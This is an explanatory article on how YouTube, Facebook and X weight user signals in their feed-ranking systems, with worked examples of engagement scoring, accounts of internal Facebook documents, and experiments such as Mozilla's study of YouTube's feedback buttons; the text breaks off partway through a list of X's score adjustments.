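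A single network can struggle to learn targets that have little in common, because an internal feature that helps predict clicks may interfere with predicting ratings. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided part of the network into smaller components called experts and had the network learn a separate mixture of them for each target. They also added a small side network that estimates how much a video's position in the list affects viewers' responses. People are more likely to click on videos near the top, so without a correction the system would treat its own past rankings as evidence of what viewers like.

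Separate targets allow the system to give up some watch time for satisfaction, but how much it gives up depends on the weights, which Google did not publish. "Satisfaction" here includes both likes and ratings. The industry usually counts a like as engagement, and viewers are asked for a considered opinion only in the ratings.

Goodrow says YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. It also asks them why they rated it high or low. As at Meta, a model predicts the missing answers. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data to check the predictions against them, but has not published how well they match.

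By a rough calculation from this definition, a video that a user will watch for ten minutes, with a 0.3 chance of rating it four stars or more, yields three valued minutes on average. A four-minute video with a 0.9 chance yields 3.6, so it scores higher despite having less than half the watch time. But if both videos have a 0.9 chance, the longer one scores higher, with nine minutes to 3.6. Valued watchtime therefore discounts minutes that viewers regret but still rewards length, which gives creators an incentive to pad a video if they can do so without losing the fourth star. YouTube doesn't disclose how this measure enters the ranking formula, so the actual incentive may be weaker.

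Goodrow adds that the system weighs the same action differently for different people. If someone shares nearly everything they watch, including videos they rate at one or two stars, their shares will count for little. This is a sensible way to handle ambiguous behavioural signals, but it requires some survey answers from that person or from people like them.

### Demoting videos that some viewers like

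Surveys cannot help when a viewer likes a video that YouTube would rather not promote. Goodrow gives the example of someone who reports being very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube had already limited recommendations of a few kinds of video, even if viewers watched them. In 2011 it stopped recommending videos that its classifiers judged racy or violent, and in 2015 it began to demote sensational tabloid material.

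In 2019 YouTube extended this to "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, such as claims that the moon landing was faked. Human evaluators in many countries assess videos and channels using published guidelines, and YouTube consults experts such as doctors on medical claims. Evaluators judge whether a video is borderline by considering, among other things, whether it is inaccurate, deceptive or potentially harmful. They judge how authoritative it is by answering separate questions about the speaker's expertise and reputation. A model trained to imitate these judgements then assesses every video on the site. YouTube ranks borderline videos lower in recommendations, and ranks authoritative ones higher when the subject is news or information.

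These item-level scores can override a prediction that a particular viewer will watch and enjoy the video. Among YouTube's changes up to that point, this is the clearest example of a restriction that does not depend on what the individual viewer does or says.

YouTube reported a 70% fall in U.S. watch time of borderline videos from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to. YouTube defined the category, built the classifier and measured the fall itself, and any borderline videos the classifier missed were presumably left out of the totals both before and after the change. The figure also excludes viewing through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites, and YouTube says most views of borderline videos come from sources other than the recommendations it counted. Without the starting level, readers can't work out how many hours the 70% represents. The fall is probably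 real, since demoting a category should reduce how often people see it, but the figure is weak evidence of how much misinformation people watched overall.

YouTube seems to have lost little by restricting borderline videos, so it didn't have to choose between its viewers and its income. After it demoted tabloid videos earlier, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with placing no limits on them. Many advertisers also refuse to appear beside borderline videos, so YouTube says it loses revenue whenever someone watches one.

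### Mozilla's test of the buttons

YouTube also gives viewers ways to say what they don't want. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested whether they work. In the experiment, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter, which added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022, *Does This Button Work?*). The researchers randomly varied what pressing the button did. For some volunteers it sent YouTube a dislike, and for others it sent "not interested" or "don't recommend channel", or removed a video from their watch history. For a control group it sent nothing.

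From December 2021 to June 2022 the volunteers shared 567,880,195 recommendations. Mozilla and researchers at the University of Exeter built a model to judge whether two videos were similar. They paired each rejected video with later recommendations to the same person and calculated the share of pairs that were too alike, which they called the bad recommendation rate. A comparison with the control group then gives the share of unwanted recommendations that each control prevented. Engadget reported the results:

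| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than user complaints. People who often press "dislike" may differ from those who never do, but here everyone had the same button and only its effect varied. However, the volunteers had chosen to install an extension for reporting regrettable videos, so they may not be typical YouTube users, and the outcome depends on an automated measure of similarity.

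YouTube objected to Mozilla's findings in a statement to the New York Times, which The Independent quoted. It said that "Our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had not taken account of how its systems work. The first point has some merit, because a viewer who rejects one bad cooking video may still want others, and Mozilla's measure would count the next one as a failure if the two were similar enough. Oddly, though, removing a video from the watch history, which expresses no opinion about it, prevented more than twice as many similar recommendations as pressing "not interested". This suggests that YouTube's recommendations depended more on what people watched than on what they said about it.

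*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) reported a much better result for the same "Not interested" button. The researchers first built up each account's interest in an assigned topic until the topic took up more of the home page, then tried different ways to remove it. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of such recommendations from the home page on average. Neither phase had much effect on the recommendations beside a video that was playing.

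The gap between 11% and 88% probably comes from what the two studies tested. Mozilla followed people with long, mixed histories as they used YouTube normally, while the later audit introduced a single topic and then tested how well it could be removed. So the button can work when someone uses it persistently on the home page, but it does little for an ordinary viewer who presses it now and then. In the audit's survey of 300 adult American users, 44% didn't know the button existed.

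Mozilla proposed that YouTube could treat user feedback as the most important signal, above watch time and engagement. This would give stated preferences more weight, but most of the ranking would stay the same for the many people who give no feedback, unless YouTube predicted their preferences from the feedback of the few who do.

### What YouTube says it optimises now

All of this describes older versions of the system. YouTube says in its current help pages that the algorithm aims to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". The signals it lists include how long people watch, what they ignore, and their likes, comments, "not interested" feedback and survey answers. Todd Beaupré, the company's senior director of growth and discovery, said in 2025 that YouTube was trying to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do, according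 to Search Engine Journal.

In an interview that YouTube published on September 1, 2026, Beaupré named long-term user value as the objective, measured by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. He said no single metric is a good indicator of value on its own, and gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. The weight on each signal varies between people, and for the same person from moment to moment. Time spent may matter more on a television, while a like may reveal more on a phone, where the button is easier to press.

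This stated intent is close to what critics of watch time have asked for, but outsiders can't check it. Beaupré was speaking to a colleague on the company's own channel and gave no data on how much the surveys change the ranking. If the weights differ by person, device and moment, publishing a single list of them would explain little.

Watch time still strongly influences the people who make videos. PPC Land notes that when creators test alternative titles and thumbnails, YouTube picks the winner by watch time per impression, which is the quantity the 2016 model predicted. From February 2027, new creators will need 8,000 qualified watch hours, or 20 million views of short videos, to join the programme that shares advertising revenue. Even if YouTube ranked videos only by satisfaction, it would still be choosing from videos whose makers had good reasons to consider watch time. YouTube also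 changed one of the signals for short videos in June 2026, when it replaced the dislike button with a heart.

### Holding secondary measures above a floor

With several goals in play, a change that improves one can unintentionally damage another. For example, adding a feature to a model may alter the mix of videos on the home page. To address this on YouTube, Google uses Automated Constraint Targeting (ACT), the method introduced earlier for keeping secondary measures above a minimum. Chang and colleagues centred their experiments on a model whose prediction of long-term user satisfaction is the primary objective.

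YouTube shows some users random pairs of videos, and ACT uses these pairs to estimate a weight's effect before it goes live. ACT scores both videos in each stored pair with a proposed formula, selects the higher-scoring one, and averages the secondary measure over the selected videos.

Suppose the secondary measure is the share of videos with some desirable property, and the formula adds w points to any video that has it. The floor is 0.5. Four invented pairs are enough to follow the procedure:

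| Pair | First video | Second video | Weight at which the winner changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 points, lacks the property | 8 points, has it | Above 2.5 |
| 2 | 9 points, has it | 6 points, lacks it | Never |
| 3 | 7 points, lacks it | 6.5 points, has it | Above 0.5 |
| 4 | 8 points, lacks it | 5 points, lacks it | Never |

In this example, ACT tests w = 0, 1, 2 and 3. At w = 0, only the winner of pair 2 has the property, so the estimate is 0.25, which is below the floor. At w = 1, the second video wins pair 3, which raises the estimate to 0.5 and meets the floor. ACT selects w = 1 because it is the smallest weight that meets the floor, even though w = 3 would raise the estimate to 0.75.

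Suppose engineers retrain the main model and the first video in pair 3 goes from 7 points to 8. A fixed weight of 1 no longer changes the winner, and the share drops back to 0.25 even though no one changed the guardrail. When ACT next runs, it calculates that w must be 2. ACT calculates w separately for the live system and each experimental version, so that engineers compare versions held to the same floors.

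Trying every combination of weights quickly becomes impractical, because ten possible values for each of ten weights make ten billion combinations. The general method searches for the weights of small groups of related measures together. On YouTube, Google adjusts the measures one at a time, which is safe only if adjusting one barely affects the others. When Chang and colleagues reversed the order for two measures, ACT produced the same weight for the first of them as before.

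They also checked the estimates against 100 past experiments on live traffic. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in the first measure was 0.82, so the estimates account for about two-thirds of the variation. That makes them useful as a guide, but a floor that appears to hold on stored pairs can still fail in practice. In the test described earlier, the first measure still fell under ACT by nearly three times the usual shift from retraining.

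The second measure concerned how YouTube ranks different video formats. It rose by 0.39% with a fixed weight and changed by 0.03% with ACT, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers say the change they made to the system lowers this measure, and they don't explain why it rose instead. The result shows that ACT kept the measure steady, but it is poor evidence that ACT can counteract a fall.

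Chang and colleagues want the floors so that viewers have a consistent experience, creators have stable incentives, and engineers can tell whether an experiment has improved the primary objective or only shifted a secondary one. The last reason is about running a product efficiently. Stability can be good for users, but it also preserves whatever balance the platform already had, even if that balance was bad.

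The primary objective, the prediction of long-term satisfaction, is the part of the system closest to a viewer's interests. The guardrails protect other measures from changes meant to improve that objective, so enforcing a floor may reduce predicted satisfaction somewhat. Chang and colleagues don't report what happened to the primary objective in their tests, or any outcome for viewers such as regret or wellbeing.

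On the published evidence, ACT protects product metrics. It would protect users to the extent that the chosen measure tracked their benefit and the floor was high enough to matter. The method allows this. Chang and colleagues list responsibility among the goals of modern recommenders, and a minimum share of authoritative videos in news recommendations, for instance, would fit the same mathematics. But Google chooses the measure and sets the floor, and it has not disclosed either.

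## Facebook's 2018 engagement weights and the signals it later removed

In November 2017 Facebook chose a new goal for its News Feed, which it announced in January 2018. Adam Mosseri, who then ran News Feed, told CNN that the company slightly overvalued time spent and undervalued interactions between people. YouTube had responded to a similar concern by surveying viewers about videos. Facebook chose instead to reward conversation, using a new measure it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

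Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim of the 2018 change was to improve users' well-being. He cited research that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people than interacting with friends and family, and he expected users to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that the company also had a less publicised motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had for years been posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

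Outsiders know this because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied more than 1,300 internal documents. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, catalogues them. Many of the documents are notes by employees arguing for a change, so they are better evidence of what staff measured and proposed than of everything management considered.

### How Facebook set the points

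Facebook had a little over a month to decide how much each action should count. These are the points it settled on for the first half of 2018, as reported by Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. A photo or video was enough for a message or reshare. Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different points for event replies.)

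Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Facebook also looked at experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many original posts people would later write.

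A comment may deserve more points than a like because it encourages the person who receives it to post again, which helps a service that is running short of personal posts, but that doesn't mean a third person benefits from seeing the post that attracted the comment. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the surveys also seemed to leave out the content of the posts and comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that significant research had gone into MSI and that the company had run three tests before launch.

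Facebook measured success by these points and organised the feed to produce as many of them as possible. One part of the ranking, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. A viewer could therefore see a post partly because it was likely to start arguments among other people.

### A family photo against a political attack

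Suppose a cousin's holiday photo and a friend's reshare of an attack on a politician compete for the top of someone's feed. The table uses Facebook's points with invented probabilities and assumes that everyone involved is a close friend, so no multiplier applies.

| Predicted response | Points | Photo | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
| "Love" reaction | 5 | 0.06 × 5 = 0.30 | 0 |
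| "Angry" reaction | 5 | 0 | 0.10 × 5 = 0.50 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.02 × 30 = 0.60 | 0.03 × 30 = 0.90 |
| Downstream interactions | | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Score | | 1.40 | 2.45 |

The attack ranks first even though the viewer is eight times as likely to like the photo. One extra percentage point in the chance of a comment adds as much to the score as thirty extra points in the chance of a like, whether or not the comment is friendly. If all the interactions on the attack were between strangers, the 0.3 multiplier would cut its score to about 0.74 and the photo would rank first, but the multiplier does not lower the score of an argument among friends.

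In 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the case of a BuzzFeed list titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The list had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment was long enough to count as significant and no share had added text, the list earned 545,000 points before any multiplier. If all those people were strangers to one another, the multiplier would have reduced the total to 163,500 points, equal to 163,500 likes between close friends.

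### What researchers, publishers and parties reported

The change did some of what Facebook wanted. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. They also report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But time spent looking at News Feed had risen, according to an internal note from November 2019 that Metz cites. Time in the feed and time on the whole platform can move in different directions, but neither article explains the difference.

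The gains also varied by place and didn't last. By April 2018 optimising for the new metric was reducing daily use among people with Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook had adopted a mixture of MSI and video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of times people opened Facebook.

Users were less pleased than the activity figures suggested. They found posts from close connections more meaningful, but in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018 many said the quality of their feeds had declined. Data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In November 2018 another researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and saw the same problem with other popular publishers.

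Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted to the 2018 change. In an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that parties in Poland described a "social civil war" online. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

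The parties are explaining their own behaviour, and a party that has become more hostile has a reason to blame an algorithm. Nobody could compare these parties with similar ones on a Facebook that had kept the old ranking. But publishers described the same incentive, and Facebook's own data on comments and clicks were consistent with it, so the mechanism is fairly credible.

Evidence from outside the company has similar limits. About fourteen months after the change, a report by the tracking company NewsWhip found that divisive topics were doing well and angry reactions dominated many pages, according to Nieman Lab, which added that such material might have risen without the algorithm's help. Another study, covered in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, found that engagement with local Republican party pages had risen on Facebook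 by the autumn of 2018 but not on Twitter. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

In a 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, Facebook defended the change as driven by research on well-being. It argued that ranking on one platform could not explain polarisation across society, which had been growing in the United States for decades before social media. That is a reasonable answer to people who blame Facebook for national divisions, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that the points system rewarded publishers and political parties for writing angrier posts.

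### Cutting the angry reaction to zero

Facebook gave users five emoji reactions beside the like button, and in 2017 began to count each as five likes. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji took slightly more effort and suggested a stronger emotional response. This caused a problem with the angry emoji, because people also used it to object to posts. Zuckerberg once told a user that the angry reaction was a way to signal dislike. However, using it would lead Facebook to show similar posts more often.

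*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook cut the weight of each reaction to that of four likes in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, and staff proposed giving the emotions different weights. Facebook rejected a worldwide version at the last minute, and one employee later wrote that the company had chosen caution over distinguishing between emotions. Some employees also defended anger as a core human emotion or as something that protest movements might need.

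Further research found that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, and in September it reduced anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. According to an internal document from July, the team had discussed with the communications department whether a weight of zero or 0.5 for anger would be easier to defend externally.

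After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Merrill and Oremus report no percentages. Facebook changed other weights in the same round and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes, so the change to the angry reaction may not explain the whole effect. Dani Lever, a Facebook spokeswoman, said the company continued to study which content creates negative experiences so that it could distribute less of it.

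The click counts make it less surprising that usage did not fall. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion times for "love" and 63 billion for likes. Even at five points each, the angry clicks would have come to about 2.1 billion points, roughly 3% of the total from likes alone. Removing them left most of the feed unchanged but could still affect the posts where they were concentrated.

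In the example above, setting the weight of angry reactions to zero lowers the attack's score from 2.45 to 1.95, which is still higher than the photo's 1.40. Angry people also comment, and each significant comment counted six times as much as an angry reaction originally did.

### Removing downstream predictions for civic and health posts

Data scientists also targeted predictions of what would happen further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing the role of these predictions in ranking civic and health information helped limit the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020.

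Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other content. According to her April 2020 account of the meeting, quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but didn't think the company could apply it broadly. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote. Downstream predictions existed to increase MSI, so removing them would almost certainly reduce it. The condition was circular because the company would have been judging a correction to its metric by that same metric. The reporting doesn't show whether usage fell, or by how much.

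About sixteen months later, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the engineering vice-president responsible for ranking, said the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive categories such as politics. Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the workshop paper with Cunningham, other researchers and platform staff, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that two other platforms, which he could not name, had said privately that they did the same.

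A restriction on civic and health posts works only if the system can recognise them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan for countries at risk of violence, says that the classifier for civic content had low coverage in many of them. The planners therefore wanted to test three measures that ignore what a post is about:

- Slow down posts that are moving quickly along a chain of reshares.
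- Demote posts that have already passed through two or more reshares.
- Remove the downstream share prediction for all content.

The test would run for a month in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. Facebook would divide three per cent of users among the measures and use another one per cent as a control group. It would track inflammatory content and misinformation alongside MSI and the number of visits. The plan does not include results, but a commenter wrote on it that demoting deep reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

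Measures of this kind avoid arguments about whether a particular post is harmful, but they also hold back harmless posts that spread in the same way. Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne said in Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* that the company demoted distant reshares sparingly because doing so affects benign speech along with misinformation. Haugen's explanation, which is compatible with Osborne's, was that Facebook did not want to lose the extra content that reshares supply.

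In the example, removing only the downstream prediction leaves the attack ahead of the photo, 1.45 to 1.30. Also removing the angry reaction lowers the attack's score to 0.95, and the photo ranks first. Guardrails can work in combination even when each looks ineffective alone, so a company that tests them one at a time may reject changes it should keep.

### Demoting posts that users called "bad for the world"

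Both of those changes removed signals from the ranking formula, but Facebook also ran a set of experiments, called "P(Bad for the World)", that added a prediction. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, describe how the company asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Facebook trained a model to predict which other posts users would rate bad, and moved the worst ones down the feed.

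The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a second version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. This version left more objectionable material in the feed and had no effect on visits or time spent, and management approved it. Roose and colleagues do not report the size of either effect.

A mild demotion changes the order of posts only when their scores are already close. In the example, multiplying the attack's score of 2.45 by 0.5 lowers it to about 1.23, which puts it below the photo. Multiplying by 0.7 lowers it to about 1.72, and the attack stays on top.

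Osborne told the New York Times that Facebook never changes News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no power to make decisions. But the internal summary gave the fall in visits as the reason for trying a different approach.

It is harder to say whether management was wrong to care about fewer visits. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a person's reflective side decides whether to open the app, so fewer visits would suggest that the feed had become less valuable to its users. But if people open Facebook out of habit or to follow a quarrel, fewer visits could be an improvement. The survey also asked about the world rather than the viewer. Someone can enjoy a post that harms other people, and tracking how often that person returns won't detect the harm.

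The length of a test can also affect its result. In 2019 Facebook stopped using its existing quality predictions for some users, in what it called a minimum integrity holdout. Stray says these people used the platform less. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee interviewed with him, says that keeping such protections took two years to benefit the business, and that a short test would have made them look harmful to it. The "bad for the world" demotion might also have benefited the business eventually, but nobody outside the company can check.

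Demotions had a more basic weakness because post scores had no upper limit, as a data scientist discovered in 2019. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion, and halving such a score still left the post far above everything else in the feed. Even stronger demotions could be too weak, according to an October 2019 report described by Bloomberg. If engagement terms multiply a post's score by 300, a 90% cut still leaves it with 30 times its original score. Capping the engagement terms would have addressed this more directly than any further penalty.

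### Feeds without reshares or without ranking

Internal tests mostly measured what people saw and did. During the 2020 American election, academics and Meta researchers jointly ran two experiments that also tested whether changing the feed altered what people thought. Consenting users took part from late September to late December.

In the first experiment, which included about 23,000 people, Facebook removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a randomly chosen group. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*. This group saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news. Their political attitudes and hostility towards the other party did not change detectably.

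*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) describes the same group's second experiment, which covered more than 23,000 people on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram. It replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People shown the newest posts first spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources on both, though on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more from politically moderate friends. The change again had no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge.

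The increase in untrustworthy content makes sense if the ranked feed demoted some posts as well as predicting engagement. Switching to a chronological feed removes both the engagement predictions and any safeguards built into the ranking.

Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that the ranked feed in this comparison was not Facebook's usual one. Several days after the election, as Roose and colleagues reported at the time, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to secret scores for the quality of news publishers. Mainstream outlets became more visible and highly partisan pages less so. The change was one of several emergency measures, some of which Facebook kept until February 2021. Bagchi and colleagues found that misinformation fell in the control group's feeds during this period, and warned that readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm suppresses misinformation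 better than a chronological feed does.

The criticism limits how far the experiment's results apply to other years. Because assignment was random, the study is still good evidence of how a chronological feed compared with the ranked feed Facebook was running that autumn. It is weaker evidence about the effects of the 2018 weights, because emergency measures were in place and Facebook had already set the angry reaction's weight to zero and removed downstream predictions for civic posts.

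Neither experiment could test what the Polish and Spanish parties had described. A participant without reshares still read posts written for an audience that had them. If Facebook removed reshares for everyone, parties and publishers would have less reason to write attacks, and that effect might be larger or smaller than any change in one person's opinions after three months.

### How Meta ranks the feed now

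In January 2025 Meta reversed its policy of reducing political content. Meta said in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that Facebook would treat civic posts from people and pages a user follows more like any other post, and would rank them using signals such as likes and views. Meta would also recommend more political content to people who appeared to want it. The announcement gave no weights, so it doesn't show whether predicted comments and shares count for as much on political posts as they did before 2020.

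Meta's public description of Feed also says little about politics, only that the company continues to refine its approach. It gives more detail about predictions, sorting the main ones into three groups by how well they identify posts that a person will value. Meta says it tends to use the first group most. That group includes the chance that someone will "meaningfully interact" with a post through some combination of commenting, reacting, sharing and viewing. It also includes the number of further comments or replies a post is likely to get if the viewer comments on it or shares it, which is similar to the downstream prediction that Facebook removed for civic and health content. The second group includes the survey-based prediction of whether someone will find the post worth their time.

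## X's published ranking weights and experiments that re-rank its feed

Facebook's 2018 points became public because an employee copied internal documents. X first released its code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and published its own ranking weights that spring and again in August 2026. Outsiders can compare the two sets to see how the weight it gives a like, a reply or a complaint has changed. Researchers have also compared and re-ordered the X feed without the company's help. Their work provides evidence of how the feed affects users, which the weights alone don't show.

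### The 2023 formula

Twitter's 2023 system followed the usual stages. According to Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), it gathered about 1,500 posts for each request, roughly half from accounts the user followed, and a neural network called the Heavy Ranker made the detailed predictions from several thousand features.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this was the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. Twitter adjusted the weights too often to keep them in the main code, so it had to publish them in a separate file, which it had already changed once by the time he wrote.

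In X's published ranking weights, a like counted 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author engaged with counted 75, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a personal site that documents the code. A report counted about −369, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

Narayanan approved of two features of the formula. It gave negative feedback a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts as unwanted. It also seemed to leave out implicit actions such as dwelling, or pausing on a post while scrolling. He expected that optimising for such actions would promote trashy posts that people can't help staring at, even if they would never share them.

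### A transformer that reads the user's history

X published a new system on January 20, 2026. Elon Musk, who owns the company, had promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), but the first update listed in X's notes is dated May 15.

The central model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots. X adapted it from Grok, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. Phoenix uses a record of what the user has liked, replied to and shared to predict how they will respond to each new post. X (2026) says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", so engineers no longer have to choose which summaries of a person's behaviour to give the ranker.

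To keep the older design from using a signal, engineers could delete the features computed from it, but in the new design they would have to remove that kind of action from the history.

Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates in its batch, so X can reuse the scores. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a commentary on the August code, X keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, so someone who refreshes the feed in that time may get posts from the same pool.

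X still ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted user actions. The notes it released in January list fifteen actions, including likes, replies, dwelling on a post, blocks and reports, but don't give their weights.

### The weights X released in August

X published its working weights on August 13, 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026). The 2026 figures below come from *X published the real rules of reach*, a marketing agency's transcription of X's file (Foreground Digital, 2026). JOPR gives the same values for likes, replies, copied links, viewing time and reports, and Li and Gao confirm the weights on replies and quotes. The table also includes three 2023 weights from Twitter's own list, for profile visits, long stays in a conversation and negative feedback.

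| Predicted response | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | Not listed |
| Quote | Not listed | 5 |
| Copying the link | Not listed | 20 |
| Sharing by private message | Not listed | 5 |
| Following the author | Not listed | 4 |
| Visiting the author's profile | 12, if the user likes or replies to something there | 0 |
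| Opening the conversation and staying two minutes | 10 | Not listed |
| Viewing time, per second | Not listed | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −74, shared with muting and blocking | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | See above | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | See above | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Foreground Digital lists twenty weights in all, while JOPR counts about sixty predictions, so the table covers the main ones only.

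The ratios between weights are more informative than their sizes, because doubling every weight would leave the order of posts unchanged. A predicted reply used to count 27 times as much as a predicted like and now counts 10 times as much. X has also added weights for several ways of sharing a post privately, such as copying its link. Private sharing may be a better sign than a public argument that someone found a post useful, but this is a guess, since people also send friends posts to laugh at.

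### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

JOPR explains that the formula multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will take that action, predicted before the viewer sees the post. The formula does not count the likes or reports the post has already received, so a claim that circulated after the release, that one report cancels 468 likes, is mistaken. The claim came from dividing the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5.

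The weights also have to allow for how rare some actions are. Suppose a typical viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The like then adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the score, and the report subtracts 0.0001 × 234 = 0.0234, so the two almost cancel out. If a report had the same size of weight as a like, predicting it would have almost no effect on the score. According to Foreground Digital and JOPR, a comment in X's code explains the weights this way. The weights therefore do not simply measure how much the company values each action.

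Past actions still matter indirectly. If many people report an author's posts, a model trained on those reports may predict more reports, and X's moderation systems may also respond. But the effect on the score will vary by viewer.

### Scoring two posts

Suppose a user follows two accounts, neither of which follows back. One posted a guide to reading an energy bill, and the other posted an insult aimed at supporters of a political party. The example below uses X's weights with invented predictions.

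| Predicted response | Weight | Guide | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.08 → 0.040 | 0.04 → 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 → 0.010 | 0.015 → 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.004 → 0.020 | 0.03 → 0.150 |
| Quote | 5 | 0.001 → 0.005 | 0.006 → 0.030 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.003 → 0.060 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |
| Viewing time, in seconds | 0.004 | 20 → 0.080 | 15 → 0.060 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.0002 → −0.009 | 0.001 → −0.043 |
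| Report | −234 | 0.00001 → −0.002 | 0.0002 → −0.047 |
| Score | | 0.204 | 0.195 |

The guide scores slightly higher. Without the two negative predictions, the insult would score 0.285 and the guide 0.215, so even very small chances of a complaint can decide the order. Under the 2023 weights for likes, reposts, replies, negative feedback and reports, the insult would have scored 0.292 and the guide 0.086, mostly because replies had a higher weight.

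X then adjusts the scores. JOPR describes several steps, three of which could change the result here:

- **Posts from strangers.** X multiplies their scores by 0.75. If the user did not follow the guide's author, the guide would fall to 0.153 and the insult would rank first. Replies and reposts get the same reduction even when the user follows the person who made them.
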